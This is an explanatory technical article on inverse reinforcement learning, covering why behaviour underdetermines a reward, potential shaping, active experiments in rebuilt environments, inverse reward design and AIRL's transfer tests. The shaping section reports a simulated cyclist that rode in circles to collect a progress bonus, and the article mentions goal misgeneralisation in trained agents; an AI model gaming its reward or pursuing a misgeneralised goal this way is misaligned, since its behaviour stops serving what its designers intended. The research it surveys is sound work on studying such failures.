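# Testing whether a learned objective is real by moving it to new environments

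## Why behaviour in one environment does not fix a reward (1998 to 2000)

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring the objective of a person, animal or machine (the agent) from its behaviour. The objective is expressed as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each state of the world, or to each state and action, and so defines what the agent is to maximise. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, posed the problem in 1998. It has no unique answer, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Two reward functions can produce the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another. Researchers have therefore tried to detect wrong answers by changing the environment, first for inferred rewards and later for the goals of trained agents, including language models.

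### States, actions and rewards

The usual model is the Markov decision process. An example is a walker at a fork in a path. The *states* are the fork, s, and two villages, x and y. At the fork the walker has two *actions*, left (L) and right (R). The *dynamics* give the probability of reaching each next state, given the current state and action. L always leads to x and R to y, and a walker who reaches a village stays there forever, so x and y are "absorbing" states. The walker likes the right-hand path because it follows a river, and does not care about the villages. So the *reward* is 1 for taking R at s and 0 for everything else.

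A *policy* is a rule for how likely the agent is to take each action in each state. The *discount factor*, written γ, sets how much later rewards count: with γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for 0.9 of the same reward now, and a reward two steps away for 0.81. The *value* of a state under a policy is the discounted sum of all the rewards that follow, averaged over chance. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads:

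$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

where T stands for the dynamics and V for the values of the next states. For the walker, R is worth 1 and L is worth 0, so the best policy is to take R.

*A survey of inverse reinforcement learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2021) lists three ways to define a reward: as a function of the state alone, of the state and action, or of the state, action and next state. The choice is mostly a matter of notation within one environment, but it makes a large difference once the dynamics change.

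### Why infer a reward instead of copying the behaviour

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for a good policy. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an observer watches an agent, called the expert, assumes it is pursuing some reward, and looks for the reward that best explains its behaviour. Rudolf Kalman posed an early version of this problem in 1964, before it was called IRL, when he asked whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by watching an optimal controller.

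Imitation learning has a more modest aim, which is to find a policy that does as well as the expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses IRL for this purpose. It gives an algorithm whose policy comes close to the expert's performance whether or not it recovers the reward the expert was maximising. That is enough if the policy will be used in the same environment as the expert.

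The argument for learning a reward is that it should still apply when the environment changes. Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the point that a slight change, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a learned policy useless, while the reward stays as good as it was and can be used to compute a new policy. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) quotes Ng and Russell's description of the reward as "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

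Robert Lucas (1976) had made a sharper version of this argument two decades earlier in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*. He criticised the practice of fitting equations for consumption, investment and prices to past data and then using them to predict the effects of a tax or spending plan that no government had tried. The equations summarise the decisions of people who were choosing what was best for them under the old policies. Under a new policy, different decisions are best, so the equations change. Comparing policies with such a model is therefore invalid, however well it fitted past data or made short-term forecasts.

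Lucas illustrated the size of the error with an investment tax credit. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how firms respond to tax changes, assuming that firms treat every change as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to vanish next year has good reason to buy its machines now. With a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15%, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always temporary credit would move the desired stock of capital about seven times as much as Hall and Jorgenson's method implied. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the factor was about 4.5. The firms in this calculation seek profit throughout, and only the rules they face differ.

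This is the "Lucas critique". Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite it as the reason for wanting the specific reward an agent faces rather than just one that reproduces its behaviour. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a financial example in which predicting the effect of a tax on trades requires knowing investors' preferences for trading, not just their past trades.

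Lucas thought that outsiders could forecast people's responses only where they shared those people's view of the disturbances the people were trying to predict. An agent with an ordinary objective but a mistaken picture of its new surroundings will also behave strangely, so odd behaviour after a change of environment does not by itself prove that somebody got the objective wrong.

### Too many rewards fit

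All of this assumes that the observer can recover the right reward. Cao and colleagues credit Russell's 1998 paper with the observation that this problem is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a single answer. The simplest example is a reward that is the same for every state and action. Every policy is then optimal, including the expert's, so the walker's right turn is as consistent with caring about nothing as it is with liking the river.

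Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the whole set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and called the size of that set "degeneracy". For rewards that depend only on the state, their condition is short. Number the actions so that the expert's choice in each state is $a_1$. Let $P_a$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and R the list of rewards, one per state. Let V be the list of state values under the expert's policy, which R fixes through $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

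$$P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$$

in every state. In words, no other action leads, on average, to a better next state than the expert's own. A reward of zero everywhere passes, because 0 ≥ 0. Any constant passes too, since all states then have the same value and it makes no difference where an action leads. And if two rewards pass, so does their sum, and so does either of them multiplied by a positive number.

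Cao and colleagues mention a less obvious solution, which is to give the same positive reward in every state for the action the expert took and zero for any other. The expert's policy is clearly optimal under this reward, but the reward only restates the policy. In a new environment, it would reward an agent for repeating what the expert used to do, and IRL was supposed to improve on that kind of imitation.

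Ng and Russell's remedy was to add preferences about what a reward should look like. Their method picks the reward that makes the expert's action beat the next best one by the widest margin, with a penalty on large rewards that pushes the reward in most states towards zero. This gives a linear programme that a computer can solve efficiently, usually with a unique answer, but it gives no evidence that the answer is true. For example, if a walker enjoys a hundred small pleasures along a route, the method could easily return a single large reward instead.

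Watching for longer does not help either. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain possible after an infinite amount of data, and found that observing an expert always leaves many. It helps a little if the expert sometimes errs. An entropy-regularised expert maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, so better actions are more likely but none has probability zero. Such an expert would choose at random under a constant reward, so a preference for R rules that reward out. The frequencies of its choices also show how much better R is. However, one large family of wrong rewards still fits the expert's behaviour.

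### Potential shaping

The family comes from work on making agents learn faster. Trainers often add extra rewards for progress, a practice called shaping, which can produce behaviour they did not intend. In lecture slides on shaping, Klassen (2016) quotes a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

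Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the kind of bonus that cannot do this. Give each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward of each step

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Moving to a state of higher potential adds a bonus, and moving back subtracts the same amount, apart from the discount. When the discounted bonuses along any endless route are summed, the $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the first step cancels the $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ from the second, and so on, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends on where the route starts, not on what the agent does, so every policy's value from a given state shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

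This argument does not use the dynamics, so shaping defined on the state, the action and the next state is harmless in every environment with the same states and discount factor. The 1999 paper also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can lead to a worse policy in some environment.

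For a trainer this is a guarantee. For an observer it is bad news, since an expert with a shaped reward behaves exactly like an expert without one. The observer can attach almost any number to each state and no observation of the expert will object. Skalse and colleagues prove that entropy-regularised experts have the same blind spot, because shaping lowers the value of all actions in a state by the same Φ(s) and so leaves the gaps between them alone. (For noisy experts, Cao and colleagues had already given a formula for every reward that fits a given policy.)

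### How a harmless change becomes a harmful one

Although shaping never alters the best policy, the observer cannot ignore it because of how learners store rewards. Many methods fit a table r(s,a), with one number for each state and action, regardless of the next state. Cao and colleagues point out that this loses nothing in a fixed environment, because one can always average a reward over the next states. But that average depends on how likely each next state is, so it may be wrong in an environment where those probabilities differ.

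Go back to the walker, with γ = 0.9 and a true reward of 1 for R at the fork. Put a potential of 2 on village x and 0 on s and y. The shaped rewards are:

- L at s leads to x, so it earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8.
- R at s leads to y, so it earns 1, as before.
- Each further step in x earns 0.9 × 2 − 2 = −0.2.
- Each further step in y earns 0.

Staying in x for ever is worth −0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = −2. So L is worth 1.8 + 0.9 × (−2) = 0, and R is worth 1. These are the true values, and a walker with this reward turns right. (The example needs x to go on charging 0.2 a step. In a terminal state, where rewards stop, the potential has to be zero.)

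Suppose the paths are rerouted so that L leads to y and R leads to x. The river still runs along the right-hand path, and the walker still likes it. But an agent that maximises the old table turns left, because L earns 1.8 and then nothing, while R earns 1 and then −0.2 a step for ever, which comes to 1 − 1.8 = −0.8.

| Reward in use | L before | R before | L after | R after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
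| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped, written on (s, a, s′) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaped, stored as a table r(s, a) | 0 | 1 | 1.8 | −0.8 |

The shaping added a bonus of 1.8 on the left-hand path and subtracted it again at x. After the rerouting, the bonus is still on the left-hand path and the deduction is still at x, so one path gets the bonus and the other gets the deduction.

In general, the table contains the term $\gamma\sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which uses the old dynamics T. Under new dynamics T′, the term would be harmless if it used T′ instead. The difference between the two versions is $\gamma\sum_{s'} \left(T(s' \mid s,a) - T'(s' \mid s,a)\right)\Phi(s')$, which here is +1.8 for L and −1.8 for R. Adding this to the true values of 0 and 1 gives the 1.8 and −0.8 above.

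Fitting rewards on the state, the action and the next state would make the shaping harmless, but it creates a worse problem. Before the rerouting, taking L in s never leads to y, so a learner could assign any reward to that step and still fit the data. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the dynamics have changed, a reward of this form can fit the old environment perfectly and have any expected value in the new one. A table r(s,a) has no entry for those unseen steps, so it avoids this problem but still has the one with shaping.

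After the rerouting, an imitator that copied "turn right" would get the full reward of 1, while an agent optimising the inferred reward would get 0. The expected advantage of inferring a reward, that it transfers better than a policy, depends on inferring the right one.

### What one can test, and how

A "learned objective" can be a reward inferred from an expert, as discussed so far. It can also be a reward model fitted to human judgements, and the difference matters for testing. People compare pairs of behaviours and mark the better one, and a learning algorithm fits a reward that would explain their choices. These comparisons also leave the reward partly undetermined. Skalse and colleagues show that, with unlimited data and a particular pattern of human error, comparisons of whole episodes still allow some shaping. Comparisons of arbitrary fragments of behaviour rule out that shaping,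 and leave the reward undetermined only on steps that are impossible in the environment where the comparisons took place but may be possible in others.

The trainers of an agent know the reward, since they chose it, but they do not know whether the agent's behaviour follows that reward or something that merely correlated with it during training. When a trained agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues the wrong goal, researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. No table of numbers records the agent's goal, so an observer must again infer it from behaviour.

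An inferred reward or a reward model can be optimised afresh, so one can run a *retraining test* by training a new policy on that reward in a changed environment and scoring the policy by the true reward. Comparing the two rewards number by number instead would be misleading, because harmless differences between them can be large. Arora and Doshi describe a suitable measure, the inverse learning error, which is the gap in true value between the expert's policy and the policy trained on the inferred reward. For the walker's shaped table, the gap is 0 at the old fork and 1 at the rerouted one. Computing it requires knowing the true reward, which is easy in a simulation and usually impossible with a human expert.

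The appropriate test for a trained agent is a *redeployment test*, in which experimenters put the agent, unchanged, into a changed environment and see which goal it pursues. Because the agent is not retrained, a failure cannot come from bad retraining, as it can in a retraining test. It can still come from incompetence, if the agent can no longer get anything done in the new environment.

In both cases, a pass is harder to interpret than a failure. Suppose the potential on x had been 0.5 instead of 2. After the rerouting, the table would give L a value of 0.45 and R a value of 0.55, so a newly trained agent would turn right and get a perfect score even though the reward is still wrong. This swap cannot detect any potential on x below about 0.56.

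Redeployment has a similar limit. Suppose the tester reroutes the paths for an agent that turned right at the old fork. An agent trying to reach village y will now turn left, while one that likes walking by the river will turn right again. The rerouted fork is a *distinguishing environment* for "reach y" and "walk by the river" because the two objectives call for different behaviour there. But an agent that only has a habit of turning right will also turn right again. To distinguish it from the agent that likes the river, the tester needs a fork where the river runs on the left.

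## Watching the expert in chosen environments (2016 to 2017)

An observer who could build new forks at will and watch the same walker at each one should be able to rule out one wrong reward after another.

Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, had already done something close to this. They considered a teacher or firm that wants to steer someone's behaviour and can attach small rewards to some states. The teacher or firm guesses the person's reward, offers incentives that would work if the guess were right, and observes how the person behaves. If the person doesn't behave as intended, the guess was wrong, and the new behaviour rules out other guesses as well. Because the aim is to steer behaviour, the method stops once the incentives are good enough, even if much of the reward is still unknown. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving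 Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, aimed to learn the reward itself, and changed the environment's dynamics instead of adding incentives.

### Rebuilding the environment

In Amin and Singh's set-up, the states and actions stay the same throughout, but for each environment the experimenter chooses where each action leads and with what probability. The experimenter then sees the agent's whole policy in that environment, which is optimal for its reward. The reward is one number per state, so it could reflect the walker's liking for the river only if the riverside path were a state of its own.

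For a given environment and policy, Ng and Russell's condition is a set of linear inequalities on the rewards. The rewards that satisfy it form a polytope, a solid with flat faces, in a space with one dimension per state. A second environment gives a second polytope, and the true reward must lie where the two overlap. Adding more environments can shrink the overlap but never enlarge it.

Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that takes the shortest route to square x from anywhere in a maze. The agent may value only x, or it may also value square y, though less, and pass through y when doing so adds no steps. The experimenter can test this by moving the walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four. If the agent now heads for y, it values y too, and the distances give some information about how much.

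Observing the expert in more environments cannot remove all ambiguity about the rewards. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change the best policy in any environment. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this "representational" unidentifiability and compare it to the choice between dollars and cents.

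They also prove the converse, that any two rewards that differ by more than scale and shift have different sets of optimal policies in some environment. To construct that environment, they first rescale both rewards so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1. If the worst or best state differs between the two rewards, a choice between two states will separate them. Otherwise, some state in between must have different values, such as 0.3 under the first reward and 0.6 under the second. They then offer a choice between that state and a gamble with a 45% chance of the best state and a 55% chance of the worst. An agent with the first reward takes the gamble, while an agent with the second declines it.

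Potential shaping caused trouble in a single environment, but it is no longer a problem here. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on two states, so a reward with one number per state can reproduce it in every environment only if Φ has the same value in every state. In that case the term is a constant.

An indifferent agent could still happen to act as if it strongly wanted cheese in one maze after another. No experiment can rule this out, so Amin and Singh require their method to be right only about agents that do care about something.

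### Halving the interval

An experimenter who can impose any dynamics can use a two-stage procedure. They first find the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. In each pair of states, the agent can stay where it is or move to the other one, and its choice shows which it prefers. Many pairs fit into one environment, so each round halves the number of contenders.

The second stage finds the value of every other state by comparing it with a gamble between the best and worst states. Suppose a mouse has three compartments. An empty one is worth 0 to it, one with cheese is worth 1, and one with seeds is worth 0.3. The experimenter does not know the value of the seeds. From the seeds, the mouse can stay for good or take a door, which leads to the cheese for good with probability p and otherwise to the empty compartment for good. Staying is worth 0.3 a step and the door is worth p a step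 on average, so the mouse takes the door whenever p is above 0.3. The experimenter narrows down the value of the seeds by setting p each time to the middle of the interval that could still contain it.

| Environment | Chance of cheese | The mouse's choice | The seeds are worth between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | door | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | stay | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | door | 0.25 and 0.375 |
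| 4 | 0.3125 | door | 0.25 and 0.3125 |

After ten environments, the interval is less than 0.001 wide. With more compartments, the experimenter can run all the searches at once by giving each state its own gamble. The number of environments therefore grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the allowed error. For a thousand states and an error of 0.001, about thirty environments are enough.

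Real experimenters can't make actions lead wherever they like, so Amin and Singh also considered an experimenter who has to choose from a limited set of environments. Under their greedy rule, the experimenter calculates how much of the space of candidate rewards the least informative possible result in each environment would eliminate, then picks the environment where that amount is largest. They prove that this rule comes close to the best possible strategy if the experimenter can run a logarithmic factor more experiments.

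They tried it on simulated 10 × 10 mazes in which the experimenter could only place walls. One square was worth 10 to the agent, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. They measured the largest error in the estimated reward of any square. Estimates from one maze, using Ng and Russell's preference for large margins and small rewards, had an error above 5 even with the best maze and settings, which is worse than guessing 5 for every square. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had brought the error down to 0.27. The better of two ways of drawing mazes at random had reached only 0.97, which the greedy rule had matched after 16 mazes. Random drawing also seemed to have stopped improving, so beyond some point it mattered which mazes were used, as well as how many.

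### When somebody else chooses the tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a setting closer to everyday work, in which a person faces a series of tasks and brings the same underlying concerns to each, such as staying healthy and not breaking the law. These concerns form an intrinsic reward, θ, which is unknown to the learner. Each task adds a known reward, R, and the person acts optimally for θ + R. In one example, R rewards a self-driving car for completing a parallel park, and θ covers the courtesy of not boxing in the neighbours.

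Here θ can be identified up to an additive constant. Its scale is determined because the known task rewards serve as a unit of measurement. If θ were doubled, courtesy would weigh twice as much against parking, and the person would behave differently in some task.

If the learner chooses the tasks, it can run the same kind of search by varying a task reward instead of offering gambles. In each state the person can stay, or leave for a reference state worth 0. The learner adds a task reward of −0.5 for staying. If the person stays, θ in that state is at least 0.5, and the next task can try −0.75. The search runs in all states at once, and it needs no tournament because the reference state is given. So the number of demonstrations grows as log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states.

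Amin and colleagues then let an adversary choose both the environments and the task rewards. For each task, the learner proposes a policy. A policy counts as a mistake if it falls short of the person's optimum by more than ε, and the person demonstrates the right behaviour only after a mistake.

Their algorithm keeps an ellipsoid of candidate rewards and acts on the one at its centre. A mistake means that the demonstrated policy beats the proposed one under the true reward, although it did no better under the central candidate. This puts the true reward on a known side of a plane through the centre. The algorithm discards the other half and fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around what is left. With d unknown rewards, the volume shrinks each time by a factor of at least $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. A small region around the true reward always survives, so the shrinking has to stop, and the total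 number of mistakes is at most

$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\epsilon}$$

With ten unknown rewards between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, that comes to about 1,065 mistakes. Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of d log(1/ε) mistakes. In their proof, the adversary sets the task rewards so that each comparison is as close to even as possible. The learner is then wrong about half the time, and each answer only halves an interval.

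The bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they occur. If the adversary repeats one task for years, the learner copies the first demonstration and never errs again, while θ stays as ambiguous as it was after one environment. A mistake can then follow as soon as the task changes. Amin and colleagues prove that if no possible task could produce another mistake, the learner's estimate is within ε of the truth, but a learner that does not choose its tasks cannot ensure that this condition is met. A long record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about the reward unless the tasks were varied enough to expose an error.

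### A written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applied similar reasoning to a reward written by an engineer, instead of to behaviour. In its example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She has grass and dirt in mind, and writes a reward that works well for both. When the robot encounters lava, her reward has no sensible value for it, and a robot that follows the reward literally may drive straight in.

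They treat the written reward, called the proxy, as an observation about what Alice wants. Their assumption is that designers tend to choose proxies that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. Let w* stand for the weights of the true reward on features such as "grass" or "lava", and w̃ for the weights Alice wrote. Let M̃ be the training environment, and φ(ξ) the feature totals along a path ξ. Then

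$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \xi \sim \pi(\xi \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\right]\right)$$

The expectation is the true reward a robot would earn in training if it followed the proxy. The number β measures how good a designer Alice is. At β = 0 she picks proxies at random, and when β is large she almost always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the proxy Alice wrote.

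Two candidate rewards might agree on grass and dirt, but one penalises lava and the other ignores it. There was no lava in training, so Alice's proxy earns the same under both, as does every other proxy she might have written. The formula therefore gives the two candidates equal likelihood, and they keep their prior probabilities. A candidate that favours grass gets a low likelihood, because a designer who liked grass probably wouldn't have written a reward that avoids it.

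The robot then has to act on these probabilities. Averaging over the candidates would waste them, since a candidate that likes lava can cancel out one that hates it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of likely rewards and take the path that does best under the worst of them. (Rewards have no natural zero, so "worst" depends on a reference point. In their trials, comparing with typical behaviour in training worked best.)

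They tested this in a gridworld called Lavaland. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps had 5% lava. They counted the share of runs in which the robot touched lava, under four conditions:

- The robot has a separate indicator for lava, but the designer never considered what weight it should have.
- Two sensors agree throughout training, but lava looks like grass to one and like the target to the other.
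- The robot has no lava indicator, only 50 raw measurements per square, and the designer fits a reward to samples of grass, dirt and target.
- A classifier first labels each square as grass, dirt or target, and the reward uses the label.

The cautious robot touched lava less often than the literal one and avoided it reliably in the two simple conditions. The results were much the same with raw measurements. Every method did much worse with the classifier. For the literal robot, this was because the classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square as a target. The cautious robot had to infer a reward from the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of the measurements. It is much easier to find a linear reward that fits the training behaviour when the designer's own reward is a linear function of the raw measurements.

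### Asking an expert and interpreting a designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that ordinary IRL can approximate their method. The robot works out how the proxy would make it behave in training, treats that behaviour as a human demonstration, and infers a reward from it. Alice's accidental weight on lava has no effect on the inferred reward, because nothing in training depended on it. On this view, a written reward is informative only about the environments its author had in mind, just as a demonstration is informative only about the environment where it took place.

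Amin and Singh's experimenter gets new evidence by watching the expert in a new environment. Alice's robot gets no new evidence and never finds out whether lava is bad. It only works out that her reward doesn't settle the question, so it keeps away. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would also keep away from an unfamiliar pot of gold, and they expected progress to come from asking the designer follow-up questions.

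*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) asked such questions without changing the environment. In its example, a user adjusts the reward of a flight-booking program until it picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never wrongly chose one, and later it buys her one. To avoid this, the method has her choose between two rewards, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She wants neither flight, but her choice shows how she feels about flying at night.

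Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people write a separate reward for each environment and combined the results as evidence about one true reward. In their user studies, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing a single reward for all the environments, and the shortfall in true reward in new environments was 69.8% smaller. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, came closest to joining the two approaches. Their program searches for the environment in which a revised reward from the designer would be most informative. In a simplified driving task, the environments it found tended to be ones where the current reward failed.

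### What the proofs need

The strongest results assume that the observer sees the expert's complete policy, including what the expert would do in rarely visited states. Amin and colleagues partly relax this assumption by letting the expert demonstrate single runs, but the bound then grows with d²/ε². These runs have to start from the state where the learner went wrong, because an expert who starts over might never reach that state.

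The fast searches also need nearly free choice of environment or task. Later active methods, such as the one in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), choose from a fixed list and come with error bounds. And the reward has to stay the same while everything around it changes, so the argument fails if a mouse stops liking cheese when it is in an unfamiliar maze.

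Inverse reward design allows for an imperfect designer, but it assumes that the designer's errors follow the formula and that something close to the true reward is among the candidates. The IRL proofs are stricter because they require an expert who immediately understands each new environment and chooses optimally in it. Suppose the mouse makes one mistake and stays with the seeds when the door offers a 50% chance of cheese. The experimenter concludes that the seeds are worth at least 0.5. From then on the mouse correctly takes the door every time, so the interval closes in on 0.5 instead of 0.3, and none of the later choices contradicts that answer.

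## Retraining on a learned reward in a changed environment (2017 to 2026)

Amin and Singh's experimenter could rebuild a maze and watch the expert in each new version, but many observers have only recordings from a single environment. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tried to infer a reward from such recordings that would still work after the environment changed. They restricted what the reward could depend on, then tested it by training a new agent on the learned reward under altered dynamics. Later researchers changed the inference method but mostly kept the test.

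### Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning

Adversarial IRL (AIRL) trains a policy and a discriminator against each other. The policy learns to imitate the expert, and the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. The policy earns more reward for steps that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon had used this arrangement in 2016 for generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), but GAIL yields only a policy. Once the policy matches the expert, nothing distinguishes their steps, so the discriminator outputs one half everywhere and is useless as a reward. Fu and colleagues got around this by fixing the discriminator's form:

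$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert, π(a|s) is the current policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and f is a learned function. When the policy matches the expert, D is still one half everywhere, but this now requires $e^f$ to equal π, so f is the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities.

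For an entropy-regularised expert, this logarithm is the *advantage*, the value of the action minus the value of the state. Suppose the walker at the fork is such an expert, with R worth 1 and L worth 0. The walker turns right 73% of the time, and f is −0.31 for R and −1.31 for L. A new agent trained on f at the old fork would behave correctly, but f only reflects how often the walker took each path. Fu and colleagues call a reward like this "entangled" with the dynamics, because it depends on where the actions led during training.

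To separate the reward from the dynamics, they split f into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

The function g is the reward and depends only on the state. The terms with h are potential shaping. Fu and colleagues intend h to capture whatever concerns the future, so after training they discard h and keep g. In a deterministic environment where the true reward r depends only on the state, the advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), so g = r and h = V fit exactly. It remains to show that no other g and h fit.

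### When the split recovers the true reward

If some other g and h also fit, the two expressions must be equal, so the error h − V must be the same for every state that can follow s. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. If chains of these links connect all the states, a condition Fu and colleagues call decomposability, then h − V is the same everywhere and g equals the true reward plus a constant.

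The walker's fork violates this condition. No path leads back to the fork, so no chain links it to the villages, and g could give 5 for being at the fork while the true reward gives 0. Every walker starts there and collects the 5 once, whichever way they turn, so the extra reward doesn't affect behaviour. But if a new version of the fork lets walkers wait, an agent trained on g will wait there for ever. Fu and colleagues note that letting the agent stay put in every state satisfies the condition, if every state can be reached from every other.

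In the AIRL paper, a reward is *disentangled* with respect to a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. Its theorem is that if the dynamics are decomposable and both the true and inferred rewards depend only on the state, an inferred reward that explains the expert in one environment is disentangled with respect to all dynamics. The proof that AIRL finds this reward also assumes deterministic dynamics and training that reaches the optimum.

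Fu and colleagues also state a converse, that a reward disentangled with respect to all dynamics must depend only on the state. This is correct for reward tables r(s,a), the kind in their counterexample. It is too strong for rewards that also depend on the next state, because these can include potential shaping, which then leaves the optimal policy unchanged under any dynamics.

### A moved wall and two disabled legs

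The first experiment used environments with 16 states, four actions and randomly drawn dynamics. When the learned reward depended only on the state, AIRL recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on it was optimal under newly drawn dynamics. When the learned reward also depended on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage instead, and the retrained policy did only slightly better than random.

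The next two experiments became the standard demonstrations. In one, a point moves through a small maze to a target. During training it has to go round a wall on the left, and in the test it has to go round on the right. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot called Ant learns to run forwards, and the experimenters then shrink and disable its two front legs. Fu and colleagues report these average scores over five runs, where higher is better:

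| What produced the policy | Maze with moved wall | Ant with two legs disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| Training on AIRL's state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| Training on AIRL's reward on states and actions | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| GAIL, transferred without retraining | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the reward on states and actions encouraged the old route, which was now blocked, while the state-only reward did almost as well as the true one. With the state-only reward, the ant turned its body to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that appeared in none of the demonstrations. None of the other inferred rewards moved it forwards, and neither did the transferred GAIL policy.

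Fu and colleagues describe the behaviour from their state-only rewards as optimal or near-optimal. That is fair for the maze, but the ant reached only 41% of what the same training algorithm scored with the true reward. A state-only reward also didn't guarantee good results, since an older adversarial method that judges whole trajectories scored about −42 in the maze and −43 with the ant when using one. Fu and colleagues attribute these scores to the method learning poorly, since it did badly in the original environments too.

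### Conditions that practice violates

The theorem's most restrictive condition is that the true reward depends only on the state, which means it can't penalize an agent for the effort its actions take. In Fu and colleagues' tests without a change of environment, AIRL scored 1,840 on a simulated two-legged runner called Half Cheetah when its reward could depend on actions, and 892 when it could not.

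Luo, Cao and Yu (2022), in *Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble*, argued that this condition is too strict. Their discriminator can use actions, but it receives states and actions only as a compressed code, trained to contain as little information about the dynamics as possible. They build the reward from an ensemble of the discriminators produced during training, so that it depends less on any one policy. In four simulated control tasks with changed dynamics, their rewards were closer to the true reward than those of earlier adversarial methods and led to higher scores. *oIRL* (2020) extends AIRL's approach to policies built from options, which are actions that last for several steps.

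The proof's other conditions fail less visibly. When the dynamics are random, fitting the expert constrains only averages of h − V over the possible next states, so more than a constant may remain undetermined. Neural networks trained on a finite number of demonstrations don't reach the optimum that the proof assumes. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) criticizes AIRL's claims of transfer for lacking theoretical guarantees. Fu and colleagues do have a guarantee, but its assumptions don't hold in the robot experiments where the claims matter most.

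Replications have had mixed results. The *Benchmark Summary* of the open-source library imitation reports that its version of AIRL reached 98% of the expert's score on Ant and 63% on Half Cheetah, with a random agent's score counted as zero. These runs took place in the training environment, so they support AIRL as an imitation method but do not test transfer. The results site Wizwand lists a transfer comparison from May 2026 in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Point Maze Flipped*. After a point maze was flipped, AIRL got a normalised score of 6, while a newer method called TRIRL got 96. The maze was AIRL's best result in 2017, so its success there seems to depend on details of the set-up.

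### Sharing a reward across bodies

Gui and Doshi start from demonstrations in two environments instead of one. An ant's leg movements change a lot depending on which legs are disabled, but its torso still has to move forwards, so a reward defined on the torso should carry over to an ant with other legs disabled. Their method, TraIRL, is designed to find features like the torso's movement automatically.

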